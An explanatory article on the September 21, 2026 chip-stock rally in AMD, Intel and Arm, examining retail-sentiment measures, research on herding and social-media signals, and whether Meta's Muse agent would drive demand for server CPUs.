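# Retail euphoria and warnings of exuberance in the AI chip rally of September 21, 2026

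## What happened to chip stocks on September 21, 2026

On Monday, September 21, 2026, shares in three companies that design computer processors rose sharply in New York. Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) closed up 9.95% at $615.52, Intel closed up 12.14%, and Arm closed up 17.16% at $322.90. AMD's market value passed $1 trillion for the first time. Many traders attributed the rise to Muse, an AI agent that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had launched on September 8. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Retail investors, who are individuals trading their own money, became very optimistic about the shares. Some commentators thought they were far more optimistic than the evidence justified.

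Market value, or market capitalization, is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. In *AMD stock surge brings $1 trillion status within reach*, Nyaga (2026) put AMD's trillion-dollar threshold in June at about $613 a share, which implies roughly 1.63 billion shares. AMD closed on Monday about $2.50 above that price, which made it worth about $1.004 trillion at that share count. The day's rise of $55.70 a share added about $91 billion. Intel finished the day worth about $645 billion, some $70 billion more than on Friday.

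AMD was the fourth US chipmaker to reach a value of $1 trillion. The other three at the time were Nvidia at $5.48 trillion, Broadcom at $1.73 trillion and Micron at $1.18 trillion (Lilly, 2026, *AMD Joins NVIDIA In Elite $1 Trillion Club*). Even after its record day, AMD was worth less than a fifth of Nvidia.

Published figures for the day vary a little because reporters filed at different hours. The Reuters story that KSL ran as *AMD joins $1 trillion club as chipmakers rally on AI-driven demand* reported AMD up 9.6%, Intel up about 11.8% and the chip index up 2.7% during the session. All three gains were larger by the close. AMD peaked at $616.69, according to Lilly, and closed about a dollar lower.

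The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies with US-traded shares, closed up more than 3%. During the session it reached its highest level in more than a month, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *AMD joins $1 trillion club as shares surge to record high*. Qualcomm, best known for phone processors, was up 4.5% when Reuters filed its report. AMD and Intel are both in the index and helped pull it up, so the average gain among the other members was smaller than the index's gain.

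### What the companies sell

A CPU, or central processing unit, is the general-purpose processor that runs operating systems, browsers and other ordinary programs. It has relatively few cores, each of which can work quickly through a long, varied series of instructions. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Running an AI model mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, which GPUs do much better than CPUs. An AI server still needs CPUs to fetch data, hand work to the GPUs and run the software around the model.

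AMD sells CPUs and GPUs for personal computers and data centers. It is the closest rival to Nvidia in GPUs and to Intel in server CPUs, and it has lately begun selling complete systems that combine processors with networking gear. Intel's main business is CPUs, and unlike AMD it manufactures many of its own chips. Arm designs processors and licenses the designs to other companies, which pay a royalty on the chips they sell. Of the three, only AMD had a large GPU business in September 2026, but all three had CPU businesses.

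That matters because demand for AI hardware had been changing. Companies need computing power for training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and for inference, in which the finished model runs for users. Fortune's *AMD stock jumps on OpenAI deal* (2025) described Nvidia as dominant in training and inference as an opening for AMD and Intel, because it could use a wider range of chips. Under the deal, OpenAI would install AMD's GPUs in its data centers from 2026 and could earn up to 10% of AMD's shares as the project met its milestones. In February 2026 AMD also agreed to sell Meta up to $60 billion of AI chips over five years.

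Interest in CPUs revived during 2026. Demand for the CPUs that sit beside GPUs in inference servers had helped AMD take market share from Intel, according to a Reuters story carried by KSL. The Standard's *AMD shares hit record high spark global chips rally* linked the renewed interest to AI agents, which spend much of their time operating ordinary software. That article covered an earlier session in 2026, when AMD shares jumped 18.9% after the company gave a strong forecast, a larger gain than on September 21.

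In the earlier rally, AMD rose far more than Arm, which gained 9.8%, and Intel, which gained only 2.6%, as one would expect from news about AMD's own sales. On September 21, Intel and Arm both rose more than AMD. That pattern fits news about CPUs in general better than news about one company, although prices alone are not enough to identify the news.

### The summer slump

AMD's shares were up about 185% for 2026 at Monday's prices, compared with 15.8% for the technology-heavy Nasdaq index. Working backward, they had started the year near $215 and were already up about 160% by the Friday before the rally. They had traded as high as $546 by mid-June.

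Chip shares as a group peaked in July 2026 and then slid. Investors worried mainly about the hyperscalers, the few companies, including Meta, that run the world's largest data centers. Hyperscalers' spending on AI equipment is revenue for chipmakers, so investors who doubted that the spending would pay off also had reason to doubt that the orders would continue. KSL's Reuters story also cited higher oil prices, linked to the conflict between the US and Iran, and an expectation that interest rates would stay high for longer. High rates especially hurt shares whose profits lie mostly in the future. A dollar of profit ten years away is worth about 61 cents today at a discount rate of 5% a year, and about 56 cents at 6%.

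AMD's total revenue grew by roughly 50% from a year earlier in the second quarter of 2026, and its data center revenue more than doubled to $6.7 billion. In August the company forecast third-quarter revenue above the average estimate of Wall Street analysts, but its shares fell. After such a steep climb, the share price already reflected expectations higher than the analysts' estimate.

The forward price-earnings ratio, a common measure of the optimism in a share price, divides the price by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next year. On September 21 AMD's ratio was about 41, slightly below its ten-year average of 44 but far above Nvidia's 16.3. At that ratio, AMD's expected profit was about $15 a share. Buyers paid two and a half times as much for a dollar of AMD's expected profit as for a dollar of Nvidia's, which makes sense only if AMD's profits grow much faster in later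 years or are much safer. If analysts' estimates did not change over the weekend, AMD's ratio was about 37 on Friday, and Monday's rise came entirely from investors paying more for the same expected profit.

Analysts disagreed widely about the right price for AMD. Edgeman (2026), in *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Trading 1.6% Higher*, collected their views a few days before the rally. Barclays had cut its rating in June from "overweight" (hold more than the usual share) to "underweight" (hold less). Baird had set a target of $1,250 in July. Piper Sandler had just repeated a target of $600, saying that AMD's new products were on schedule and demand still exceeded supply. AMD's share price passed that target within three sessions.

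### The recovery, and a disputed 25%

AMD's shares had already risen in each of the three sessions before September 21, partly because chip shares in general were rebounding. Accounts of AMD reaching a $1 trillion market value agree that its shares gained about 25% over five sessions, but disagree on whether those sessions include Monday, September 21. Smith (2026) wrote in *AMD Stock Crosses $1 Trillion In Market Value For The First Time* that the shares rose 9.95% on Monday "after a five-day rally" of about 25%. Read literally, this describes two separate gains, which would compound to about 37%.

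Daily prices resolve the question. Edgeman's figures cover September 15 and 16. *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Shares Up 6.4%* (Walen, 2026) gives the price for September 17, and *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Trading 2.7% Higher* (Walen, 2026) gives it for September 18.

| Session | AMD share price at the end of the day | Change on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, September 15 | $504.20 | |
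| Wednesday, September 16 | $512.50 | +1.6% |
| Thursday, September 17 | $545.09 | +6.4% |
| Friday, September 18 | $559.82 | +2.7% |
| Monday, September 21 | $615.52 | +9.95% |

AMD shares gained 22% in the four sessions from Tuesday's close to the following Monday's. A five-session gain of 25% would mean that AMD closed at about $492 on Monday, September 14, a little over 2% below Tuesday's close, which is an ordinary daily move. If the five sessions had instead ended on Friday, September 18, the starting price would have to be about $448 on September 11. But *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Trading Down 3.4%* (Hupp, 2026) recorded the shares trading at $503.60 on September 10. They would have had to fall 11% in one day and recover all of it by the next Tuesday, and no account of AMD that week mentions a crash.

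AMD's 25% gain for the week includes Monday's rise. The stock had gained about 14% before Monday. This makes the rally somewhat less extreme than the 37% reading suggests, though a 25% gain in a week is still very unusual for a company of AMD's size.

AMD's shares ended the first week after Muse's launch about where they began. They stood at about $506 around the agent's launch, according to Jones (2026), in *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Stock Price Up 5.9%*, and at $504.20 a week later. The shares climbed in the second week, as the app's popularity became visible.

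### Muse and the question it raised

Muse gives each user a computer in the cloud, where its agent can browse and run programs. *AMD reaches a $1 trillion market cap as chip stocks drive rally* (Ruberry, 2026) reported AMD's milestone alongside the news that Muse was the most downloaded free app in Apple's store by September 21, and described Meta as a key AMD customer. The bullish argument that quickly followed was that if hundreds of millions of people each get a cloud computer, someone must buy an enormous number of server CPUs, and AMD, Intel and Arm are behind most of the world's supply.

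Some reports explained the day differently. The Reuters story on KSL did not mention Muse. It quoted Thomas Hayes, chairman of the investment firm Great Hill Capital, who said that "money is moving back into the AI trade" because investors had come to see AI as the one area that could do well in an economic slowdown. StockStory's *AMD, Intel, and Qualcomm Shares Skyrocket, What You Need To Know* (2026) credited US-China talks, cheaper oil and lower bond yields.

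Skeptics of the Muse explanation also objected that nobody had measured the extra demand for CPUs. An app at the top of a download chart is attracting more new users than its rivals that week, but its rank does not show how many of them come back, how long their cloud computers stay busy, or how many of those computers can share one physical processor, all of which affect that demand. The $91 billion that AMD gained on Monday equals more than three years of its data-center revenue at the second-quarter rate, before costs. Thirteen days after Muse came out, investors who bought because of it were betting on many years of additional sales. The dispute is over how much of that bet rested on evidence about processors and how much on enthusiasm.

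## How retail sentiment is measured, what it showed, and whether it predicts returns

Retail sentiment is how optimistic small investors are about a share. Nobody polls them daily, so journalists usually infer their mood from what they post online. A common source is Stocktwits, a social network where people post short messages about investments. The company also runs a news desk, which reports the site's own sentiment readings as "bullish" if users expect a share to rise and "bearish" if they expect it to fall.

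### From posts to a score

Stocktwits users tag a message with a share by typing a dollar sign and the ticker, such as $AMD or $INTC for Intel. The site groups messages with the same ticker into a "stream". Users can also click a Bull or Bear button before posting, and the site attaches that view to the ticker, according to *Introducing The StockTwits Social Sentiment Indicator* in Howie Town, the newsletter of Stocktwits co-founder Howard Lindzon.

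Each share's sentiment score runs from 0 (extremely bearish) to 100 (extremely bullish) and covers the previous 24 hours. Howie Town's *Stocktwits Unique Sentiment Data and NEW Markets Pages* describes it as indicating whether most users posting in the stream are bearish or bullish. Clicks on the two buttons are probably only part of the input. Bruni (2024) wrote in *Chart Advisor*, an article about Stocktwits' data, that the sentiment data depend on both the level of activity around a share and the content of the messages. Software presumably judges the wording of posts that carry no tag. Neither Lindzon nor Bruni gives the formula, so a score of 84 does not mean that 84% of posts were bullish, let alone that the share has an 84% chance of rising.

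The site then converts the score into one of five labels: "extremely bearish", "bearish", "neutral", "bullish" or "extremely bullish". Lindzon does not give the cutoffs in his posts. Readings from 2025 put 48 in "neutral" and 84 in "extremely bullish", so the "bullish" band lies between those two numbers. Five equal bands of 20 points would fit these readings, but so would many other divisions. If an article reports that a share moved from "neutral" to "bullish" without giving scores, the change could be one point or thirty.

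Stocktwits shows past readings next to the current one, so users can compare it with the last week, month or year. This comparison matters because some shares have followers who are always bullish, and a score of 80 is unremarkable for a share that usually scores 78. Neither account explains whether the score already corrects for a share's normal level.

Message volume is a separate reading, also from 0 to 100, of how much users have posted about a share in the past 24 hours. It doesn't distinguish positive posts from negative ones, so an argument about a collapsing share raises it just as a celebration does. The third reading, the participation ratio, is the number of accounts posting as a percentage of the number of messages. If 150 accounts write 600 messages, the ratio is 25, and if every account writes one message, it is 100. Lindzon prefers a ratio close to 100 because a few excitable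 people can fill a stream by themselves. Stocktwits' articles about AMD and Intel usually give the sentiment label and message volume but leave out the participation ratio.

All three readings cover only people who chose to post. People who own AMD have more reason to post in its stream than people who decided not to buy it, which probably tilts the sample toward optimists. Neither description of the score suggests that it accounts for how much money a person has invested, so someone with one share may count as much as someone with ten thousand.

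### Earlier readings for Intel and AMD

Intel's retail sentiment score was 84, "extremely bullish", at 10:30 p.m. New York time on Sunday, September 28, 2025, and message volume was "extremely high". Shanthi M (2025), in *Intel Stock Flashes Sell Signal After 20% Weekly Surge*, linked the mood to rumors that Apple and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC might invest in the company. But professional analysts' average price target was $25.13, about 30% below Friday's close of $35.50.

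Intel's shares fell about 5.5% over two days, which seemed to support the analysts. On Wednesday they jumped 7.1% to $35.94, slightly above the price at which users had been so excited. Over the following year, the excited users did far better than the analysts. The US government's 433.3 million Intel shares were then a 10% stake, which implies that Intel was worth about $155 billion. On September 21, 2026, it was worth about $645 billion, although newly issued shares may account for some of the increase.

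AMD's reading that same Wednesday night was quite different. Shanthi M (2025), in *AMD’s Reported Talks To Use Intel’s Foundry Draws Brisk Chatter*, gave a score of 48, "neutral", at 1:20 a.m. on October 2. Sentiment had only risen from "bearish" to "neutral" in a day, even though the number of messages had grown 115% in 24 hours after the news site Semafor reported that Intel might manufacture some of AMD's chips. Four days later AMD announced its deal with OpenAI and its shares jumped, which the neutral score suggests retail investors had not expected.

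Retail sentiment on AMD went from "neutral" to "extremely bullish" in a single day in January 2026, as the company presented new AI chips at the CES trade show in Las Vegas. *AMD Crashes CES 2026 With All-Out Offensive Against Nvidia* (Malik, 2026) quoted one user who felt they did not own nearly enough AMD and another who praised the company for having "no hype, just a solid pipeline". AMD's shares were then up 3.2% for the year, and eleven weeks later they were up 3%, so anyone who bought because of that sentiment had gained nothing by late March.

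March 25, 2026, is the closest precedent for September 21. Arm rose 17% that day, AMD 7.3% and Intel 7.1%, and the news was again about CPUs. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei had reported that AMD and Intel were raising CPU prices, and Arm had launched the first chip of its own, designed for work such as running AI agents, with Meta as the first customer. Yet *INTC, AMD Stocks Rally* (Malik, 2026) reported that AMD's sentiment label improved only from "bearish" to "neutral" and Intel's from "neutral" to "bullish". One user was bullish on AMD long-term but was "staying away in short term", worried that news about war and oil would drag the market down. Another thought that talk of a CPU shortage was growing.

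AMD's shares rose to about 2.8 times their March 25 price by September 21. The "neutral" reading in March came before a far larger gain than had followed the "extremely bullish" January reading by then. But four readings are too few to establish a rule, and Stocktwits' news desk tends to write about shares when something is happening to them. In March, a big rise on CPU news did not produce an extreme label, so the crowd's mood before the news seems to matter too.

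### The missing numbers for September 21 and 22

A search of published reports found no Stocktwits scores for AMD, Intel or Arm on September 21 or 22, 2026, and no time-stamped posts from those days, either excited or cautious. The claim that small investors turned very bullish is plausible given the size of the gains, but without scores it is impossible to tell whether sentiment about AMD was more extreme than in January, or whether Arm's followers were more excited than Intel's.

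If the scores become available, their timestamps will matter. A score from 9 a.m. on Monday, September 21 would cover posts from Sunday morning onward, before the New York session opened, so it could be evidence that small investors were already euphoric before the day's main rise. A score from 10 p.m. would include the whole session and the evening's celebrations over the trillion-dollar mark, so it wouldn't distinguish people who helped cause the rise from those who were pleased about it.

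Other sites measure sentiment in their own ways, and their results are not interchangeable with Stocktwits' score. For example, AMD had a "bullish" tag on October 7 in a ranking of the shares Reddit users discussed most, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *AMD and Nvidia dominate Reddit sentiment as AI chip enthusiasm surges* (2026).

### What people bought

Purchases are better evidence of conviction than posts, because posting is free. Vanda Research, a firm that tracks small investors' trading, and the bank JPMorgan both estimate retail buying. The search found no such estimates for the three chip shares in the week of September 21, so it is unclear whether small investors drove the rise, joined it late, or took the opportunity to sell.

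US trade records do not name the customer, but retail purchases can be estimated from trade prices. Brokers usually send small investors' orders to trading firms that fill them away from the exchanges, often at a price a fraction of a cent better than the public quote. Suppose the best public bid for AMD is $615.50 and the best offer is $615.52. A trade at $615.518, a fifth of a cent below the offer, suggests a retail purchase, and one at $615.502, just above the bid, suggests a retail sale.

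Barber, Huang and colleagues (2020) used a version of this method in *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns*. They counted a trade reported away from the exchanges as a retail purchase if the fraction of a cent in its price was between 0.6 and 1, and as a retail sale if the fraction was between 0 and 0.4. Subtracting sales from purchases gives net retail buying. The method misses some retail trades, such as those made on an exchange at whole-cent prices.

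Every purchase also needs a seller, so if small investors as a group bought more AMD than they sold on September 21, funds, banks and other professionals sold more than they bought. Investors did not have to put $91 billion into AMD to raise its market value by that much, because the new price also applied to the great majority of shares, which did not change hands that day.

Options trading is another popular gauge of sentiment. A standard call option gives its owner the right to buy 100 shares at a fixed price until a set date, so a small sum can control a large position. Heavy trading in calls often accompanies excitement about a share, but volume alone doesn't show who was trading. A trade could be a small investor's new bet, a fund's hedge, or a sale by someone cashing in an old bet. Call buying can also help push the share price up, because dealers who sell calls often buy some of the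 shares to protect themselves. The search found no breakdown of the September 21 options volume between small investors and professionals.

### Funds that triple the daily move

Small investors can also bet on the chip industry through SOXL, an exchange-traded fund that aims to return three times the daily percentage change of an index of chip shares, before fees. Because the target applies to each day separately, the fund's return over a longer period can differ from three times the index's return, which can surprise people who hold it for more than a day.

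Suppose an index starts at 100, falls 10% to 90 on the first day, and rises 11.1% back to 100 on the second. A fund that triples the index's daily moves starts at $100 and loses 30% on the first day, leaving $70. On the second day it gains 33.3% of $70, or $23.33. It ends at $93.33, a loss of 6.7%, even though the index is back where it started.

The same arithmetic helps the fund in a steady climb. If the index gains 5% on each of two days, it ends up 10.25% higher. The fund gains 15% on each day and ends up 32.25% higher, more than three times the index's gain.

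To deliver three times the next day's return on chip shares, the fund has to adjust its exposure every evening. With $100 of investors' money, it needs $300 of exposure, most of it through contracts with banks. After a 5% rise, the investors' money has grown to $115 and the exposure to $315. The fund now needs $345 of exposure, three times $115, so it has to add $30. After a 5% fall, it would have to shed $30. A threefold fund therefore buys after rises and sells after falls, regardless of its owners' sentiment.

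If SOXL's index rose 3% on September 21, roughly in line with the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, the fund needed about $18 of extra exposure for every $100 it held. The fund has to trade near the end of the session, so its purchases can add a little to a rally that other people started. How much they added on September 21 depends on how much money was in these funds compared with total trading in chip shares.

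Traders can buy SOXL without being euphoric. 24/7 Wall St.'s *A trader banked $16 million on AMD and SOXL* (2026) described a Reddit user who announced on October 16 that they had sold both holdings for a combined gain of $16 million. The user had held AMD as a long-term bet but bought SOXL for a quick bounce after other people's panic selling. They then left the stock market because they thought it had cracked. People who lost money on the same trades have less reason to post about it, so stories like this one make leveraged funds look better than they are.

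### How Stocktwits' own people use the readings

People close to Stocktwits use its data in different ways. Bruni treats attention to a share much as other traders treat momentum, the tendency of a rising price to keep rising. One of his examples is Super Micro Computer, which makes AI servers. By February 2024, views of its Stocktwits page had risen to 30 times their May 2023 level. Views then fell, and the share price peaked shortly afterward. Bruni argues that as prices climb, it takes more and more attention to support them.

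The article also made a prediction about a current stock. On November 15, 2024, Bruni pointed to Cassava Sciences, a small drug company whose message volume was still well above its old level and whose sentiment was "bullish", and saw "a continued upward bias". Ten days later Cassava announced that its Alzheimer's drug had failed in a late-stage trial, and the shares lost more than 80% of their value in a day. One failed prediction does not refute the method, but Cassava's future depended on whether its drug worked, which its fans on Stocktwits had no way of knowing. The September bet on chip shares similarly depended on actual demand for processors.

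Lindzon is more of a contrarian. In Howie Town's *The Social 'VIX' On Stocktwits*, he compares the sentiment score with the VIX, which measures how volatile investors expect the US stock market to be. When he sees extreme fear and high message volume around a fund that tracks the market, he tends to buy. By the same logic, extreme enthusiasm would be a reason for caution, but Lindzon discusses only extreme fear. He also calls the score "just one data point".

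### Evidence from Robinhood

Academic researchers have tested such ideas on thousands of cases. Robinhood, a commission-free trading app that attracts many first-time investors, used to publish how many of its users held each share. Barber and colleagues analyzed those counts from May 2018 until August 2020, when Robinhood stopped releasing them, and published the final version of the study in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022.

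To find days when users rushed into a share, they took the shares that had at least 100 holders on Robinhood and were gaining more, ranked them each day by the percentage increase in holders, and labeled the top 0.5% as herding events. This produced 4,884 events, about nine a day. The average share had about 2,500 holders and gained 1,100 on the day. Its price rose 14%, mostly by the time the market opened. In about a third of the events, however, users rushed into a share that was falling sharply.

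Over the next 20 trading days, the shares in these events had an average abnormal return of -4.7%. An abnormal return is a share's return minus the return expected from the movement of the wider market or sector. For example, a share that fell 2.7% while its benchmark rose 2% would have an abnormal return of -4.7%. Losses were larger when the number of holders grew faster. Barber and colleagues found an average abnormal return of -1.8% across more than 20,000 events in which the number of holders grew by at least 10% in a day, and -19.6% across the 45 events in which it grew by at least 750%.

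Attention seems to draw people into these shares more than good news does. Robinhood's "Top Mover" list showed the 20 shares with the largest percentage changes that day, mixing gainers and losers. Robinhood users bought both heavily, while other small investors preferred the gainers. The list also left out companies worth less than $300 million, which created a natural experiment. Among shares with similarly large price changes, users were more likely to buy those of companies just above the cutoff than just below it.

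An outage on March 2, 2020 provided another test, because Robinhood's users could not trade for almost the entire day. Retail trades as a share of all trades fell by 0.7 percentage points for the average stock, from a typical 12.1%. For the 50 stocks most likely to attract attention, the share fell by 4.9 points from a typical 17.7%. Robinhood users therefore accounted for more than a quarter of retail trading in those 50 stocks.

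This makes it likely that small investors bought chip shares heavily around September 21, regardless of their views on CPU demand. Gains of 10% to 17% in household names and a trillion-dollar milestone are hard to miss. Robinhood users in the study tended to crowd into the same stocks. On an average day, ten stocks accounted for 35% of their net buying, compared with 24% among small investors in general. They were also more likely to rush into a stock if they had bought it heavily the day before.

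The prediction of poor returns is much harder to apply to AMD, Intel or Arm. Barber and colleagues found negative returns after herding events only in companies worth less than $1 billion, and AMD was worth a thousand times that. A few thousand buyers can push up the share price of a tiny company, and the price falls back when they lose interest. Professional investors trade so much AMD stock that the same buyers would barely move its price.

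A very popular share is also unlikely to qualify as a herding event. Apple had 645,535 holders on Robinhood at one point in August 2020, so a 10% increase would have required more than 64,000 new holders in a day. Outside these rushes, Robinhood's users did not do especially badly. Barber and colleagues found that the users' overall performance was not reliably different from zero after standard adjustments, and an earlier study of the same data by the economist Ivo Welch reached a similar conclusion.

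### Evidence from social media posts

Robinhood's figures recorded only what people held. J. Anthony Cookson, Runjing Lu, William Mullins and Marina Niessner studied investors' opinions in *The Social Signal* (2024), using posts from Stocktwits, Twitter and Seeking Alpha, a site for longer articles about investing. They focused on the 1,500 companies discussed most on Stocktwits, and included only days when a company had at least ten posts there. For each company and day, they measured sentiment (how bullish the posts were) separately from attention (how many posts there were).

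High sentiment came before slightly higher returns the next day, while high attention came before lower ones. Both tended to accompany a large price move on the day itself. So for a day like September 21, when a share's followers are probably both cheerful and unusually talkative, the study gives one small reason to expect a further gain and another to expect a setback, and a "bullish" label reflects only the first.

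In January 2021, small investors on Reddit drove the price of GameStop, a struggling video game retailer, to many times its earlier level, and large numbers of new users joined investing sites. Cookson and his co-authors found that sentiment's power to predict the next day's returns fell to zero afterward. The drop came from the new users' posts, while existing users' posts remained as informative as before. Attention was still associated with lower returns. An exciting rally tends to bring in newcomers, and Stocktwits' public score does not separate their posts from those of regular users.

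The same four researchers later studied the whole market in *Market Signals from Social Media* (Cookson, Lu and colleagues, 2025), building daily indexes of sentiment and attention for 2013 to 2021. They removed the part of each company's readings explained by news coverage and the company's usual level, averaged the rest with more weight on larger companies, and combined the three sites. They also excluded Stocktwits users who posted more than 1,000 times in a day, who were probably bots.

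High market-wide sentiment typically followed about five days of rising prices, and the market lost some of those gains over the next 20 days. In a January 2025 draft, Cookson and colleagues estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in sentiment, a fairly ordinary swing, predicted a 20-day S&P 500 return that was 0.37 percentage points lower. High attention also came before weak returns, but in that case the market had usually been falling already and continued to fall.

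Small effects can be valuable to someone who bets on them repeatedly. In the paper's simulation, a strategy that adjusted its holdings daily according to the two indexes earned an average of 4.6% a year more than a safe investment. Its Sharpe ratio, which divides that extra return by how much the returns fluctuate, was 1.2, well above the stock market's historical figure. The 0.37-point effect is of little use to someone deciding whether to buy AMD on a single day, since it is about a twenty-seventh of what the stock gained on September 21 alone.

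It is also unclear which of the two studies applies to a chip rally. One linked sentiment to slightly higher next-day returns for single companies, while the other linked it to lower returns over the next month for the market as a whole. Three large chipmakers rising together fall between a single company and the whole market, and the studies cover different time horizons.

Cookson and colleagues found that market-wide sentiment follows past returns, while attention follows heavy trading. The link with returns came mainly from bad days. Sharp falls in the market made posters gloomier and more talkative, but sharp rises had no detectable effect on sentiment or attention. If single shares behave at all similarly, part of any bullish reading just reflects past price gains. AMD had gained about 25% in five sessions, which by itself suggests that its owners were happy.

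AMD's returns over the next month would be a poor test of the 4.7% average loss from the Robinhood study, even if that average did apply to AMD. Suppose AMD's abnormal returns typically vary by 3 percentage points a day, a modest assumption for a share that had just moved 6.4% and 9.95% in two of its last three sessions. Over 20 trading days, independent daily moves would typically add up to a swing of about 13 points in either direction. If those swings follow a bell curve, AMD would have about a 36% chance of beating its benchmark over the month, compared with 50% if retail euphoria had no effect.

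## Why Meta's Muse agent was expected to need more server processors

The argument for buying CPU makers because of Muse was a chain of claims, some much better supported than others:

1. Every Muse user gets a computer in Meta's cloud, which keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta announced this itself, so it is firm.
2. That computer runs on CPUs, while GPUs elsewhere run the AI model. This is close to certain, given how such software works.
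3. Each user's computer needs a lot of CPU time. Measurements of similar agents vary widely, and several suggest modest use.
4. Hundreds of millions of people will use Muse. On September 21 this was a forecast about a 13-day-old app that Meta had launched only in the US.
5. Meta will have to buy new CPUs instead of using ones it already owns. This is plausible, but outsiders did not know how much spare capacity Meta had.
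6. AMD, Intel and Arm will get the business. As a group they very likely would, but they compete with each other for it.

### A computer for every user

Muse gives each person a "dedicated secure computer with its own browser", according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). This is a virtual machine, a computer defined in software that shares a physical server with others. It holds the agent, the person's data and their passwords, and other people's agents cannot reach it. People send Muse instructions by message, and it can open web pages, fill out forms or book travel.

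The virtual machine runs Linux, and a user's data leaves it only for inference and telemetry (reports on how the software is running), according to eesel AI's *What is Meta Muse?*. The AI model, Muse Spark, therefore runs elsewhere. Companies normally run such models on GPU servers that many users share, because a GPU set aside for one person would sit idle most of the day.

A second agent, called the Sentinel, runs on the same virtual machine and has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. That adds some CPU work to every step on the web, and some GPU work if the Sentinel uses an AI model. Meta also plans a version that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds. Encrypting a running machine's memory usually relies on CPU features, so this version could favor newer processors.

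The strongest support for the bullish argument was Muse's ability to keep working after people close the app. Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent* attributes this ability to the virtual machine. A chatbot uses very little computing power when nobody is typing, but Muse could still be using it to negotiate a phone bill while its user is asleep.

Meta says it built Muse for billions of people, and most of what they need is free. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported optional plans at $20 and $100 a month. Free access should bring in more users, which supports the bullish case, but it also gives Meta a strong reason to minimize the CPU time each one uses.

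### One errand, step by step

Suppose someone asks Muse to watch the price of a coat for 30 days and buy it if it drops below $150. An agent with Muse's design would divide the work roughly like this:

| Step | CPU work | GPU work |
|---|---|---|
| The user sends the request | Receive the message and prepare the text for the model | Run the model to understand the request and make a plan |
| Muse waits for the next check | Almost none, though the virtual machine still takes up memory | None |
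| Muse checks the price | Load the shop's page, run its scripts and do the security check | None if a simple program can find the price; a short run if the model has to read the page |
| The price drops and Muse asks for approval | Send the message | A short run to write the message |
| Muse buys the coat | Operate the browser, fill in the order form and pay | Repeated short runs to choose what to click or type next |

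Even running the model itself involves a CPU, which usually has to cut text into tokens, the word fragments that models work with, before the model can process it. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (Adiletta, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which this step took up to 49% of the wait for the model's first token.

If Muse checks the price once an hour and each check keeps one core busy for five seconds, the errand uses one hour of a single core's time over 30 days. One core could therefore handle 720 such errands, provided the checks did not all come at once. If Meta instead reserved a core for every user, the same errands would need 720 cores. Companies use virtual machines largely because they make sharing easy, although "a computer for every user" sounds like reserved cores.

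Memory is harder to share than processor cores. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured memory use in several agents' sandboxes, the isolated environments where agents run their tools. Use peaked at about 0.8 GB in a typical sandbox and 28 GB in the most demanding one. If 720 virtual machines each held 0.8 GB, they would need 576 GB in total while keeping one core busy. Meta might then have to buy servers for their memory, or just buy more memory, which would help Micron more than AMD.

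For a single chatbot answer, a CPU takes in the question, a GPU generates the reply, and the hardware is soon free for another user. An agent instead repeats a loop in which the model picks an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model.

That loop needs more GPU capacity as well. At each step the model usually receives the whole history of the task again. If each of ten steps adds 1,000 tokens, the model receives 55,000 tokens in total, although only 10,000 are new. Servers can avoid much of the repeated work by keeping earlier results in GPU memory, but they take up space. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary conversations with agent tasks on a commercial platform, and calculated that 25 GB of GPU memory could hold about 176 conversations but only 40 agent requests. So a successful Muse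 would probably increase demand for both kinds of processor, and it might not raise the number of CPUs per GPU by much.

### What researchers measured

The technical case for CPUs was public ten months before Muse. In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) timed five kinds of agent on two machines, one with a 64-core Intel CPU and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU, and the other with Nvidia's 72-core Grace CPU and a faster H200 GPU. Two of the five researchers work at Intel, which has an interest in the result.

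| Agent's job | Share of time on CPU tools, slower GPU | Share of time on CPU tools, faster GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions by searching a 115 GB collection of documents | 81–83% | up to 89% |
| Model the shapes of large molecules | 85% | 88% |
| Search the web and summarize pages (summarizing only) | 48–55% | 40–45% |
| Write and run code | 25–38% | up to 65% |

The fifth agent solved math problems with an online calculator, and the AI model took 88% of the time on the machine with the slower GPU. Electricity use varied just as much. On the faster machine, the CPU accounted for 61% of the energy used above the idle level in the document-search task, but only 11% to 18% in the math task.

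Some of the high figures depend on choices that may not apply to Muse. Raj and colleagues used models with up to 32 billion parameters, which is small for 2026, and a larger model would spend more time on the GPU. Their web agent also summarized pages with a conventional program on the CPU. If the AI model reads the pages itself, as it may in Muse, most of that work would run on the GPU.

The results for code show why better GPUs can increase demand for CPUs, with or without Muse. Suppose a task takes 60 seconds on the GPU and 40 seconds on the CPU. If a new GPU is twice as fast, the task takes 30 seconds on the GPU and still takes 40 on the CPU, so the CPU's share of the total time rises from 40% to 57%. Each task needs the same amount of CPU work as before, but the GPU can handle twice as many tasks an hour, so keeping it busy requires twice as much CPU capacity.

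The web-search test in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match for an errand like watching a coat's price. The researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the model and ran the tools on a rented cloud machine. Work on the machine itself took only 10.5% of the time in web searches, compared with 39% in coding and 62% in searching a local database. The web agents spent about half their time waiting for outside web services. Giving the tools eight cores instead of two shortened a web task by about 4% at most, but made database searches up to 13 times faster.

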